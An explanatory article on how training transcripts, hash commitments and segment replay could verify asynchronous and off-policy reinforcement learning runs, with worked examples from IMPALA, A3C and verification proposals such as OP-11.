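# Training transcripts for asynchronous and off-policy reinforcement learning

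## What is a training transcript, and how do actors and learners divide the work?

A training transcript is the record a developer keeps of a training run: the settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the model's weights saved along the way. It allows an outside party to check how the developer trained the model without taking the developer's word for it or repeating the whole run. Researchers first developed the idea for training on fixed datasets, but in reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training language models, the model generates its own training data during the run. Large systems increasingly do this asynchronously, with many machines producing data from slightly outdated copies of the model while another process keeps updating the model. A transcript of such a run needs to link each update to the data it used, and that data to the copy of the model that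 produced it.

### Who wants proof, and of what

The developer who submits a transcript is the prover, and the party who checks it is the verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers both a government that oversees companies inside its borders and states that check each other's compliance with an agreement. It treats the prover as a "covert adversary", who may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if the breach can stay hidden.

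A verifier cannot tell a harmful model from a useful one by watching the hardware, because both need the same chips and their training runs differ at most in code and data. The verifier therefore has to learn something about the training itself. One of Shavit's examples is a rule limiting the fraction of training steps that use reinforcement learning. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the developer reports 8. Nobody can simply read the fraction off the finished weights, so the verifier needs a record of the individual steps and some reason to believe it. A more elaborate rule from the same paper would cap a model's benchmark scores once its reinforcement learning on code generation had passed a certain amount of computation.

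Regulators currently depend on what developers tell them. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but its enforcement rests on self-reporting, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026). Their proposal outlines cryptographic proofs that could certify, among other things, that a run contained no reinforcement-learning phase. So far the design covers only pre-training, the long first stage of learning from existing data, and they list reinforcement learning as an open problem.

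### What the transcript contains, and how a hash fixes it

Shavit writes the transcript as T = {M, D, W}. M holds the information needed to rerun the training code, such as the learning rate, the random seed and the loss function. D is the sequence of data batches, whose order matters because each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one. W is a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. If the optimiser keeps a memory of its own, as the common optimiser Adam does with its running averages of past gradients, the checkpoint has to include it, because the next update depends on that memory as well as on the weights. M and D together nearly determine the weights, so a verifier can test W against them.

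Few developers would publish a full training transcript, so Shavit's prover at first hands over only hashes. The prover later reveals the transcript inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. Publishing the string commits the prover to the file. When the prover later produces the file, the verifier hashes it again, and changing even one bit gives a different result. The string reveals nothing useful about a large file, but a guessable item, such as a small number, needs random padding before hashing, since otherwise anyone could hash all the candidates and compare.

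A Merkle tree is a more compact way to commit to a long list. The prover hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. To open one item out of a million, the prover supplies that item and about twenty neighbouring hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. The rest of the list stays private. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose committing to a whole training dataset this way before training begins.

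A commitment fixes what the prover asserted and, if it carries a trustworthy date, when they asserted it. It doesn't show that the assertion is true, because a prover can hash a false record as easily as a true one. The verifier still needs a way to test the contents.

### Segment replay

The usual test comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, who wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to catch unreliable workers in distributed training. Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier reruns short stretches:

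1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every k updates. For each update the prover also logs which data points went into the batch, a hash of those data points, and the settings in force.
2. The verifier examines the starting weights. Either they pass a statistical test for being a fresh random draw, or they come from an earlier model with a valid transcript of its own.
3. The verifier picks a checkpoint W_t, loads it, fetches the data for the next k updates and compares that data with the logged hashes.
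4. The verifier carries out those k updates and arrives at weights W′_{t+k}.
5. The verifier measures the distance to the checkpoint that the prover reported, and accepts the segment if

‖W_{t+k} − W′_{t+k}‖₂ ≤ δ.

The distance is the ordinary Euclidean one: square the difference in each weight, add up the squares, take the root.

Jia and colleagues replay the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the dataset), reasoning that honest updates tend to be small, so a forged jump will stand out. If an epoch has S updates and the verifier replays Q segments of k updates each, it repeats a share Qk/S of the training. Their experiments had 390 updates per epoch, so with a checkpoint every 12 updates and one segment replayed per epoch, the share is about 3 per cent.

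A verifier can also pick random segments to replay, provided that the prover has committed to the transcript first and cannot predict the choice. This is good at catching widespread fabrication but poor at catching a single altered stretch. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, replaying 300 of them will find at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time. If one segment in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

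The tolerance δ is needed because an honest replay does not reproduce the saved weights exactly. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips add in different orders, and each small discrepancy affects the next update.

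Jia and colleagues measured the replay error for a small image classifier, ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, as a fraction of the distance between two models from entirely separate training runs. Over one update the error was 0.001. Over the full run of 200 epochs, with identical starting weights, batches and settings, it was 0.955, so the honest repeat ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Restricting the software to deterministic operations reduced the full-run error to 0.569, but made no difference for a larger network, ResNet-50, on the harder CIFAR-100. Segments therefore have to be short, and δ has to lie above the honest noise but far below the distance between unrelated models. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a plain-language account of the method by the same group, puts δ two orders of magnitude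 below that distance.

Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, built an attack that steers a model's behaviour while staying within the permitted error. It passed the original weight-distance test even when the prover saved a checkpoint after every update. They compare gradients instead of weights, because clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. Their random audits added 14.3 per cent to the computation. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep a chain of hashed entries and replay a random sample of them. Each entry binds the state before one update, the data used and the state after it. On a language model with about two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with this method.

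*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey, claims that partial re-running can verify "practically all properties of a training run". That claim is harder to support for reinforcement learning, where data is typically generated during training. Shavit suggests that provers commit to their data, in order, before training starts, but concedes that it is "not obvious" how to do so when the data does not exist yet.

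### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

In supervised training, somebody assembles the examples first. In reinforcement learning the examples are the model's own attempts at a task. The policy is the model considered as a rule for acting: for any situation, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. In a board game the action is a move. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

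π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) · π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) · π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

where θ stands for the weights.

A rollout is one recorded attempt, such as an episode, a fragment of a game or an answer, and a reward is a score for that attempt. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a program for computing Fibonacci numbers runs against a few unit tests with known results. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails.

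An update then changes the weights so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves 0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for each of the others. These differences are the advantages, A_i. For each answer the training code computes the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. It multiplies each gradient by the advantage, averages over the B answers in the batch, and takes a small step of size η:

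θ_{n+1} = θ_n + η · (1/B) Σ A_i ∇ log π_θₙ(y_i | x_i).

The first answer becomes more likely and the other three less so. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a refined version of this centring to train language models on mathematics and tool use.

The formula assumes that the current policy wrote the answers, which makes the training on-policy. If another policy wrote them, the training is off-policy and the plain average is biased, because the answers occur with that policy's frequencies. The standard correction multiplies each term by an importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability of an action divided by the probability under the policy that took it. If the older policy chose a token with probability 0.2 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.3, the token's term is multiplied by 1.5. Computing this ratio requires the older probability.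 Hu and colleagues store it with the rollout when the text is generated, because the generation and training software may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so recalculating it later may not give the original value.

### Actors, learners and version numbers

Off-policy data is hard to avoid at scale. One answer may take a few seconds and another many minutes of reasoning and tool calls, and in a synchronous system the entire batch waits for the slowest. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, in which generation and training each run at their own pace. An actor is the process that runs a policy to generate data, and the learner is the process that updates the policy from that data. DeepMind's 2018 system IMPALA divided the work this way for video games. Papers on language models tend to use the terms "rollout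 workers" and "trainer" instead.

Engineers number the versions of the weights. Version 0 is the starting weights, and version n is the weights after n updates. The learner sends out new weights from time to time, and each actor generates rollouts with the version it loaded most recently. The version that generated a rollout is that rollout's behaviour policy. A rollout's staleness is the learner's version number when it uses the rollout minus the version number of the behaviour policy.

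Here is a small example, in which the actor keeps the same weights until its rollout is complete.

| Learner's version | What the actor does | What the learner does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Loads version 10 and starts a rollout | Trains on other rollouts, producing version 11 |
| 11 | Continues the rollout | Trains on other rollouts, producing version 12 |
| 12 | Finishes the rollout and puts it in a queue | Trains on other rollouts, producing version 13 |
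| 13 | Starts something else | Takes the rollout from the queue and trains on it, producing version 14 |

The staleness is 13 − 10 = 3, using the version the update starts from (13) rather than the one it produces (14). Li and colleagues split the total into lag from generation and lag from waiting. Here, two of the three updates happened while the actor was still generating the rollout, and one happened while the finished rollout was in the queue.

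Other rollouts in the same batch will have different histories. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a batch for version 8 that contains answers from versions 5 and 7, with staleness 3 and 1. In the system it describes, each actor stores the version number in the buffer with its answers. Hu and colleagues ran one training run for 6,000 updates at a staleness of about four, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model at about eight. At 128 rollouts per update, 6,000 updates use about 768,000 rollouts, each with its own behaviour policy to record.

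In the example, a single update involves two versions of the model. To replay the step from version 13 to version 14, a verifier loads version 13, the rollout, its reward and the stored probabilities. The calculation doesn't use version 10, even though that version generated the data. This matters for a rule like Shavit's because, if some other model had generated the answer, the step would be closer to imitation than to a model learning from its own attempts. It remains to be settled which of the two versions the transcript must name and how anyone could check it.

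## Why do transcript checks built for fixed datasets fail on reinforcement learning?

Segment replay shows that training on a batch of data leads from one saved checkpoint to the next. It doesn't show that the prover used that data in the real run, because a dishonest prover can search for other data that leads to the same checkpoint. For fixed datasets, a reasonable defence is to make the prover commit to the data before seeing any weights. In reinforcement learning, the weights generate the data, so the prover can't commit to the data first, and this defence doesn't work in its original form.

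### Deriving the run from the dataset

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the problem Proof-of-Training-Data. A prover has trained on a dataset D* and obtained weights W*, but wants the verifier to believe that a more innocent dataset D produced them. Proof-of-Learning only had to resist forgers who use less computation than the original run, while Proof-of-Training-Data is meant to resist forgers who use any feasible amount, even more than the original run.

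A fake transcript passes segment replay if every step in it is a genuine training step. The simplest fake lists W* as the starting weights and reports no training. A subtler one starts close to W* and uses made-up data to train the rest of the way. A forger who knows the current weights can compute the gradient any candidate item would produce, then adjust or reorder items until the update points towards W*.

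The defence computes the run's random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand).

H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to d_a are the items in the dataset, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The prover chooses s_rand, a 32-bit number, which allows several experiments on the same data. One public pseudorandom generator expands s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order in which training must use the items. The verifier needs only the hashes of the items to repeat the calculation.

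Suppose a forger wants to alter an item in update 500 so that it pushes the weights towards W*. The forger needs to know the weights at update 500 to design the alteration. But altering the item changes its hash, which changes s, which changes the starting weights and reshuffles the dataset. The run then reaches update 500 with different weights, and the alteration no longer pushes them towards W*. Trying other values of s_rand doesn't help much, because the forger has to train again each time to find out where the run ends.

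Choi and colleagues argue informally that an innocent dataset is very unlikely to lead to W* from its own forced starting point. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 100 units therefore has 100!, or about 10^158, equivalent arrangements. Rearranging the starting weights rearranges the final weights in the same way, so a random start is as likely to end at any one arrangement as at any other. The argument also requires these end points to lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues do not prove. It fails for linear regression, where every start leads to roughly the same answer.

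### Checking the order for 1.3 per cent

The verifier also has to check that the run followed the forced order, but replaying the whole run would take too much compute. Choi and colleagues found that language models temporarily overfit to text they have just seen. They measure memorisation of an item as the average loss (prediction error) on held-out data minus the loss on that item. From one checkpoint to the next, memorisation should therefore rise more for the items trained on in between than for the rest of the dataset.

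The verifier samples items from the segment and counts how many rose by more than the dataset's median. If the prover lied about the order, about half should rise by that much, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 would is about 1 in 25,000.

The test requires four sets of loss calculations: the segment's items at the checkpoint before it, the same items at the checkpoint after it, some random training items, and some held-out items. Each set covers 1 per cent of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the item, so the total is 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or about 1.3 per cent of the original training computation. Replaying any suspicious segments takes additional computation.

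The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it for 18,000 updates on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass through the dataset, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. They also tested published checkpoints from Pythia models with up to a billion parameters.

A memorisation test can't reveal data that the prover never disclosed, because the verifier doesn't have that data to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added code from GitHub to one segment, equal to 5 per cent of its data, the test missed the addition. But the segment's weights had moved unusually far, and replaying it exposed the added code. Su and colleagues later found that a targeted manipulation succeeded as often with their version of the memorisation test as without it. The 1.3 per cent therefore goes towards a screening test, and replay still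 provides the stronger evidence.

### Data that does not exist yet

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol "does not apply to online or reinforcement learning", because the data is unknown in advance. Shavit had already encountered the same obstacle.

The seed formula requires every item in the dataset to produce the starting weights. In reinforcement learning, the starting weights generate the first rollouts, and the weights after each update generate the next ones. The prover would therefore need the starting weights to generate the data required to compute them.

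Some related methods avoid this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) groups preference optimisation with supervised learning because both need labelled data. A developer who tunes a model on an existing file of human preferences can hash the file and derive a seed from it as before.

The memorisation test doesn't carry over easily either. It relies on a model getting better at predicting whatever it has just trained on, but reinforcement learning makes badly rewarded answers less likely. If one answer out of four is correct, an honest update raises that answer's probability and lowers the other three. A verifier that counts the answers whose probability rose by more than the median might find only a quarter of them and reject an honest run. Accounting for the sign of each advantage might recover some of the signal. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning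 With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests whether a given prompt was part of a model's training. Because training reuses the prompts but generates new answers, the audit is based on how the trained model behaves on each prompt rather than on scores for fixed target answers.

### A new seed for each batch

Choi and colleagues extend their method to the "batch-online" setting, where datasets D₁, D₂, … arrive one at a time and the prover trains on each before seeing the next. The prover computes a new seed from each dataset and uses it to order that dataset. Each dataset has to be large enough that the prover can't keep trying orders until it finds a convenient one.

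The prover could treat each batch of rollouts as a new dataset. After version t generates 128 rollouts, the prover would hash them and use the hash to seed a shuffle. This would stop the prover from choosing the order, but the order often has little effect. If all 128 rollouts go into a single update, their average gradient is the same in any order, apart from rounding. The order matters only when the learner splits the batch into several smaller updates.

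The extension also doesn't establish where the rollouts came from. With a fixed dataset, the protection comes from having the prover choose the data before knowing the weights. In reinforcement learning, even an honest prover needs version t of the weights to generate the batch, so a dishonest prover can tailor rollouts to that version.

A dishonest prover can pass these checks without designing anything. They can take answers written by a different model, attach the rewards, hash the batch, shuffle it as required and train on it. The only false statement in the transcript is that version t wrote the answers, so the hashes match, the order is correct, and replaying the segment produces version t+1.

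A developer could also lie in the other direction. If it were close to a legal limit on reinforcement learning, it could generate the answers with version t and then declare them as a dataset bought from a supplier. The batch-online seed would look equally good in both cases.

### Lockstep training

The easiest kind of reinforcement learning to check is lockstep training, in which generation and learning take turns:

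1. Version t answers a batch of prompts.
2. A reward function scores the answers.
3. The learner makes one update from them, producing version t+1.
4. Every actor loads version t+1 before generating anything else.

The staleness is always zero because the weights that start an update are also the weights that generated its data, so a single version number describes both.

In lockstep training, nobody knows the rollouts before the run, but a prover can commit beforehand to everything that determines them: the starting weights (version 0), the prompts and their order, the reward function, and the random seeds for sampling. Version 0 and the seeds determine the first batch of rollouts. That batch determines version 1, which determines the second batch, and so on. The prover therefore has no more freedom to choose the rollouts than a prover with a fixed dataset has to choose the data order.

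This only works if the calculations are exactly repeatable. To sample a token, the software draws a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of the interval contains it. Suppose the possible tokens are "yes", with the interval from 0 to 0.65002, and "no", with the rest. A draw of 0.65 gives "yes". If another chip rounds the boundary to 0.64998, the same draw gives "no", and the rest of the answer is generated from a different word. Segment replay can use a tolerance because a rounding error changes the weights only slightly, but here it can produce an entirely different text.

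### What OP-11 asks for

The most detailed outline of a transcript for reinforcement learning is OP-11, one of thirteen open problems listed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. In their base protocol, which is for pre-training, the prover publishes a hash of the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification describes one complete training step. They present reinforcement learning as an addition to this protocol rather than a redesign, and they describe in OP-11 what the addition would have to contain.

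The specification includes the seed for each rollout, along with settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. The committed policy and seed then determine the answer, and the proof has to show that the stored rollout matches it. The protocol already requires training to be deterministic down to the last bit, which added between 1.6 and 8.2 per cent to the running time in tests on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Those figures cover only training, so making generation equally repeatable would add further running time.

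OP-11 also has the prover commit to the reward. If the reward is a rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, the rule goes into the specification. If it is a trained model, that model's own training run must also be verified. One false reward changes the update for every answer in the group, because each answer's advantage depends on the group's average. If the true rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the prover changes the second to 1, the advantages go from 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 to 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and code, where rules can score the answers and there is no reward model to verify.

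Many methods also penalise a policy for drifting too far from a frozen reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty enters the gradient, so the prover must also commit to the reference model's weights. If the reference model has a verified pre-training transcript, the new transcript can simply refer to that transcript.

The last item is clipping, a device from the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) that limits how far one batch can move the policy. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) gives a common form of the objective for one token:

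min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A).

A is the advantage and ρ is the importance ratio. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit.

With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, an error of 0.01 in a recorded probability can remove a token with a positive advantage from the update. If the behaviour policy gave the token a probability of 0.20 and the current policy gives it 0.23, the ratio is 1.15 and the token contributes to the gradient as usual. If the prover records the behaviour policy's probability as 0.19, the ratio becomes 1.21. The token's objective is then clipped to 1.2 times its advantage, which doesn't change with the weights, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient. A verifier who can load the behaviour policy can catch this by recalculating the probability.

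In lockstep training with one update per batch, the ratio is 1 for every token and clipping never takes effect. Clipping matters because PPO commonly makes several updates from the same batch. If version 20 generates a batch and the learner makes four updates from it, the fourth starts from version 23 and has a staleness of 3. The verifier still needs only version 20 to check the whole batch.

A complete record would also have to include rollouts that the learner discarded. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* explains that DAPO, a popular training recipe, discards prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong. If the transcript lists only the rollouts that were kept, a prover can leave out rollouts it wants to hide and claim that the filter removed them. OP-11 doesn't mention filtering, but the fix is fairly simple in lockstep training. The prover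 commits to the filtering rule, and the verifier regenerates the full batch and applies the rule.

### When a batch has several authors

OP-11 refers to a single policy, "the committed policy". In lockstep training, that policy is unambiguous, and the verifier needs only its weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. An asynchronous batch may contain answers from several policies. In the example from He and colleagues, the learner at version 8 trains on answers from versions 5 and 7.

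A verifier who applied the lockstep check to that batch would load version 8, feed in the committed seeds and get answers that differ from those in the transcript, and so would reject an honest prover. The clipping check would also be wrong, because it would use version 8's probabilities instead of those of versions 5 and 7. The reward rule and the reference model create no new problems, since neither depends on which version generated an answer.

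Repairing the check by accepting any answer that a recent policy version could have produced from the committed seed would let a dishonest prover choose among possible answers. With five eligible versions, the prover can generate five answers to each prompt and keep whichever one they prefer. For a batch of 128 prompts, this allows 5^128, or about 3 × 10^89, different batches, all of which would pass because their policy versions and seeds are genuine.

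Naming a version for every rollout lets the verifier check each answer against the right weights, but the verifier still can't work out which versions should have generated a batch from the commitments made before the run alone. Those commitments determined all the data in lockstep training, but in an asynchronous system the data also depends on when each actor loaded new weights and which rollouts finished first, which vary with network delays and machine load. Two honest runs with identical commitments can therefore train on different rollouts.

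### Schemes published since

No later scheme appears to extend training transcripts to this case. Su and colleagues publish the dataset and the full batch schedule before training, so they cannot include data that the model generates during training. One of the attacks they test is a "stale update", in which the provider reuses a gradient from an earlier step, and their method caught every instance. Asynchronous reinforcement learning usually computes a fresh gradient from old rollouts instead. Their test would not flag this or reveal how old the rollouts were.

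*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the prover commit to checkpoints and batch order at the end of every epoch, then replays randomly chosen segments. Recording the run as it happens would suit reinforcement learning, but here too the prover names the dataset before training starts. The experiments covered three networks with at most 500,000 parameters, none trained by reinforcement learning. No statistical detector tested caught fabricated runs that reused gradient statistics from genuine training; only replay exposed them. This is a reason to doubt that a verifier could recognise false rollouts from the training curves.

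Liu and Sharma's scheme comes closer to handling reinforcement learning because it hashes each batch when the learner uses it, so it doesn't need the whole dataset in advance. They say it works for any self-contained update function, which could include a reinforcement-learning update, but their experiments cover ordinary language-model training. For a rollout, such a record would show that the learner used the text in a particular update, but not which policy generated it.

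Some distributed training systems check the origin of rollouts. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes one that takes small fingerprints of the model's internal activations, so that outside contributors can't submit rollouts from modified or outdated checkpoints. An asynchronous learner, however, routinely accepts rollouts from outdated checkpoints.

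## How do actor-learner systems and replay buffers separate an update from its policy?

Researchers first let updates use data from older policies to train game-playing programs faster. DeepMind published several such designs between 2016 and 2019. In A3C, workers apply gradients they calculated with older weights. IMPALA puts recent experience in a queue, while Ape-X and R2D2 use a large replay buffer that also holds much older experience.

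### Late gradients in A3C

In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) ran up to 16 workers in parallel on a single machine to learn Atari games. In their best method, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), each worker is both actor and learner. It copies the shared weights, plays its own copy of the game for a few steps, calculates a gradient from those steps and uses it to update the shared weights. It then repeats the process with a new copy of the weights.

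The other workers change the shared weights in the meantime. Suppose a worker copies version 10, and three others apply their gradients before it finishes. Its own update is then

θ₁₄ = θ₁₃ + η · g(θ₁₀),

where g(θ₁₀) is a gradient calculated with version 10 from play that version 10 generated. The play is on-policy for the weights that produced the gradient, but the worker applies that gradient to different weights. To replay this step, a verifier has to load both versions, whereas replaying an update on an old rollout requires only the learner's current weights.

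A verifier who recalculated the gradient using only version 13 would reject an honest run, and Su and colleagues' test for stale updates might well reject it too.

Even "version 13" is an approximation in A3C, because one worker can start copying the weights while another is halfway through changing them, so the copy mixes two versions. Locks would prevent this by making the workers take turns, but Mnih and colleagues left them out because they slow training. The workers also share the optimiser's running average of squared gradients without locks. An exact replay would require the order of individual reads and writes to memory, which ordinary training software doesn't log. A prover could instead add locks and log the order of the updates, but would lose some of the speed. On seven Atari games, A3C reached a reference score 12.5 times as fast on average with 16 workers as with one.

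In *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018) argue for sending experience between machines instead of gradients because experience goes out of date more slowly, provided that the learning method can use off-policy data. Sending experience also helps a verifier because a single learner makes every update, so the weights again form one numbered sequence.

### IMPALA's queue

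Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, separate acting from learning completely:

1. An actor fetches the learner's latest weights.
2. It plays for a fixed number of steps without changing those weights. In the experiments on DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game environments, a fragment was 100 steps long.
3. It puts the fragment in a queue. The fragment contains the states, actions and rewards, along with the probabilities that the actor's policy gave to the actions. If the network has a recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next, the actor also sends the contents of that memory at the start of the fragment.
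4. The learner takes a batch of fragments from the queue, made up of whatever has arrived from many different actors, and makes one update.

When a fragment ends in the middle of an episode, the actor fetches new weights and continues the episode. A long episode may therefore come from many policy versions, but each fragment comes from only one.

The fastest configuration used 500 CPU cores and one GPU, with 128 fragments per batch. It processed 250,000 frames per second, more than 30 times the speed of A3C on one machine. Each action lasts four frames, so a fragment of 100 actions covers 400 frames. The system therefore processed about 625 fragments per second, enough for just under five updates. If each core ran one actor, the learner would make 500/128, or about four, updates in the time an actor took to generate one fragment. The policy that generated the fragment would then be about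 four updates old when the fragment was complete, before any wait in the queue.

### The V-trace target

IMPALA's learner trains a policy π and a value function V. V(x) estimates the total reward that π will collect from state x onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The learner moves V(x) towards a target calculated from the fragment. If an older policy μ generated the fragment, an uncorrected target reflects how well μ did, but V is meant to estimate how well π would do.

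V-trace corrects for this. For a fragment of n steps that begins at step s, the target is

v_s = V(x_s) + Σ_{t=s}^{s+n−1} γ^{t−s} · (c_s · c_{s+1} · … · c_{t−1}) · δ_t,

δ_t = ρ_t · (r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t)),

with two truncated importance ratios,

ρ_t = min(ρ̄, π(a_t | x_t) / μ(a_t | x_t)) and c_i = min(c̄, π(a_i | x_i) / μ(a_i | x_i)).

The product of the c's is 1 for the first step, and ρ̄ must be at least c̄. The bracket in δ_t measures how much better or worse a step turned out than V predicted. The target starts from the current estimate V(x_s) and adds these differences for every step in the fragment. If π and μ are the same and c̄ is at least 1, every ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary on-policy target. The same code can therefore run with or without lag, so a verifier can't tell from the training code alone whether a run was asynchronous.

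The limit ρ̄ determines which policy V ends up describing. Espeholt and colleagues prove, for the case where V can store a separate value for every state, that it converges to the value function of

π_ρ̄(a | x) = min(ρ̄μ(a | x), π(a | x)) / Σ_b min(ρ̄μ(b | x), π(b | x)).

Suppose the old policy turned left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the current policy turns left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8. With ρ̄ = 1, the smaller of the two probabilities is 0.2 for both actions, so V is the value of a policy that turns left half the time. With ρ̄ = 4, V is the value of the current policy. Raising the limit ρ̄ moves this policy from the old one towards the current one, but makes the estimates noisier.

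The limit c̄ controls how much a late step can affect the target for an early one. Without it, 20 steps with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply a late temporal difference by about 3,300. With c̄ = 1, the product of the clipped ratios cannot exceed 1. The choice of c̄ affects the speed and stability of learning, but not the value function that V converges to. Espeholt and colleagues tried ρ̄ at 1, 10 and 100, and 1 worked best.

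A two-step fragment shows the calculation. Let γ be 0.9, the value estimates for the three states 2, 3 and 4, the rewards 0 and 1, and both limits 1. The actor's policy gave the first action a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.25, a ratio of 0.5. For the second action the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and the limit cuts the ratio from 1.5 to 1. Then

δ₁ = 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2) = 0.35,

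δ₂ = 1 × (1 + 0.9 × 4 − 3) = 1.6,

v₁ = 2 + 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 3.07.

If the log wrongly records the actor's first probability as 0.25, the ratio becomes 1 and the target rises to 4.14. A wrong version label would not change the target if the logged probabilities were correct.

The policy's own update uses the same ratio. It moves the weights in the direction

ρ_s · (r_s + γv_{s+1} − V(x_s)) · ∇ log π(a_s | x_s),

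usually with a small bonus for keeping the policy varied. DeepMind also used V-trace in AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

### How much lag IMPALA could stand

Espeholt and colleagues tested V-trace with actors that lagged the learner by different numbers of updates. As the lag grew, learning held up better with V-trace than with no correction or with an older fix that adds a tiny constant to the action probabilities.

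They also increased the lag by giving the learner a store of 10,000 past fragments and drawing half of each batch from it at random. With batches of 32 fragments, as in most of their speed tests, 16 new fragments enter the store per update, and each stays for about 625 updates. The table gives the average final score from the three best settings for each method.

| Task | V-trace, new data only | No correction, new data only | V-trace, half old data | No correction, half old data |
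| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water maze | 46.8 | 40.3 | 47.1 | 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 32.9 | 29.1 | 35.8 | 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 | 5.0 | 34.5 | 2.8 |
| Finding goals | 229.2 | 94.9 | 250.8 | 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 | 16.1 | 46.9 | 11.2 |

Old data raised V-trace's score and lowered the uncorrected score on all five tasks. The ordinary lag of the queue alone ruined uncorrected training on laser tag. A simpler method, which applies the ratio only to the policy update, beat V-trace in the water maze, scoring 54.7 with old data and 51.8 without it.

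An honest developer therefore has a practical reason to store the action probabilities correctly, because training suffers without the correction that uses them. But old data is useful once that correction is in place, so a verifier can't count on developers to keep the lag short for their own benefit.

### What a queue adds to the transcript

With a queue, a single network delay can change the rest of the run. Suppose actors A, B and C each play a fragment with version 0 of the weights, and the learner needs two fragments per batch. If A's and B's fragments arrive first, the learner trains on them and produces version 1. If a slow connection delays B's fragment, the learner trains on A's and C's instead and produces a different version 1. The actors then fetch those weights, so their next fragments also differ.

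The transcript therefore needs some entries that a fixed dataset doesn't require:

- for each fetch, the actor and the version it received;
- for each fragment, the actor, a hash of the data, the action probabilities and any starting memory;
- the order in which fragments arrived, and the update that used each one.

Storing the order of the fragments takes little space. At 625 fragments per second, IMPALA would produce 54 million a day, and a 32-byte hash for each would take 1.7 gigabytes in total. The experience itself would take about 112 terabytes a day before compression, given DeepMind Lab's 96-by-72-pixel images at three bytes per pixel.

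With these entries, a verifier can replay each update but can't show that the fragments arrived in the logged order. A dishonest prover could hold back fragments it doesn't want to use and claim the network delayed them. If it secretly picks 128 of 256 ready fragments, it can choose among about 6 × 10^75 batches, all made of genuine fragments with correct version labels. An honest learner using a first-in-first-out queue can't choose its fragments, so the log is most useful if the prover commits to each arrival before the learner forms the batch.

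### Ape-X and its shared buffer

IMPALA normally uses a fragment once. A replay buffer keeps experience so that the learner can use it repeatedly, possibly long after the policy that generated it has changed. Ape-X, built by Horgan and colleagues, uses a large replay buffer and reached a median of 434 per cent of human scores across 57 Atari games. Rainbow, a strong earlier system that ran on one GPU, reached 223 per cent.

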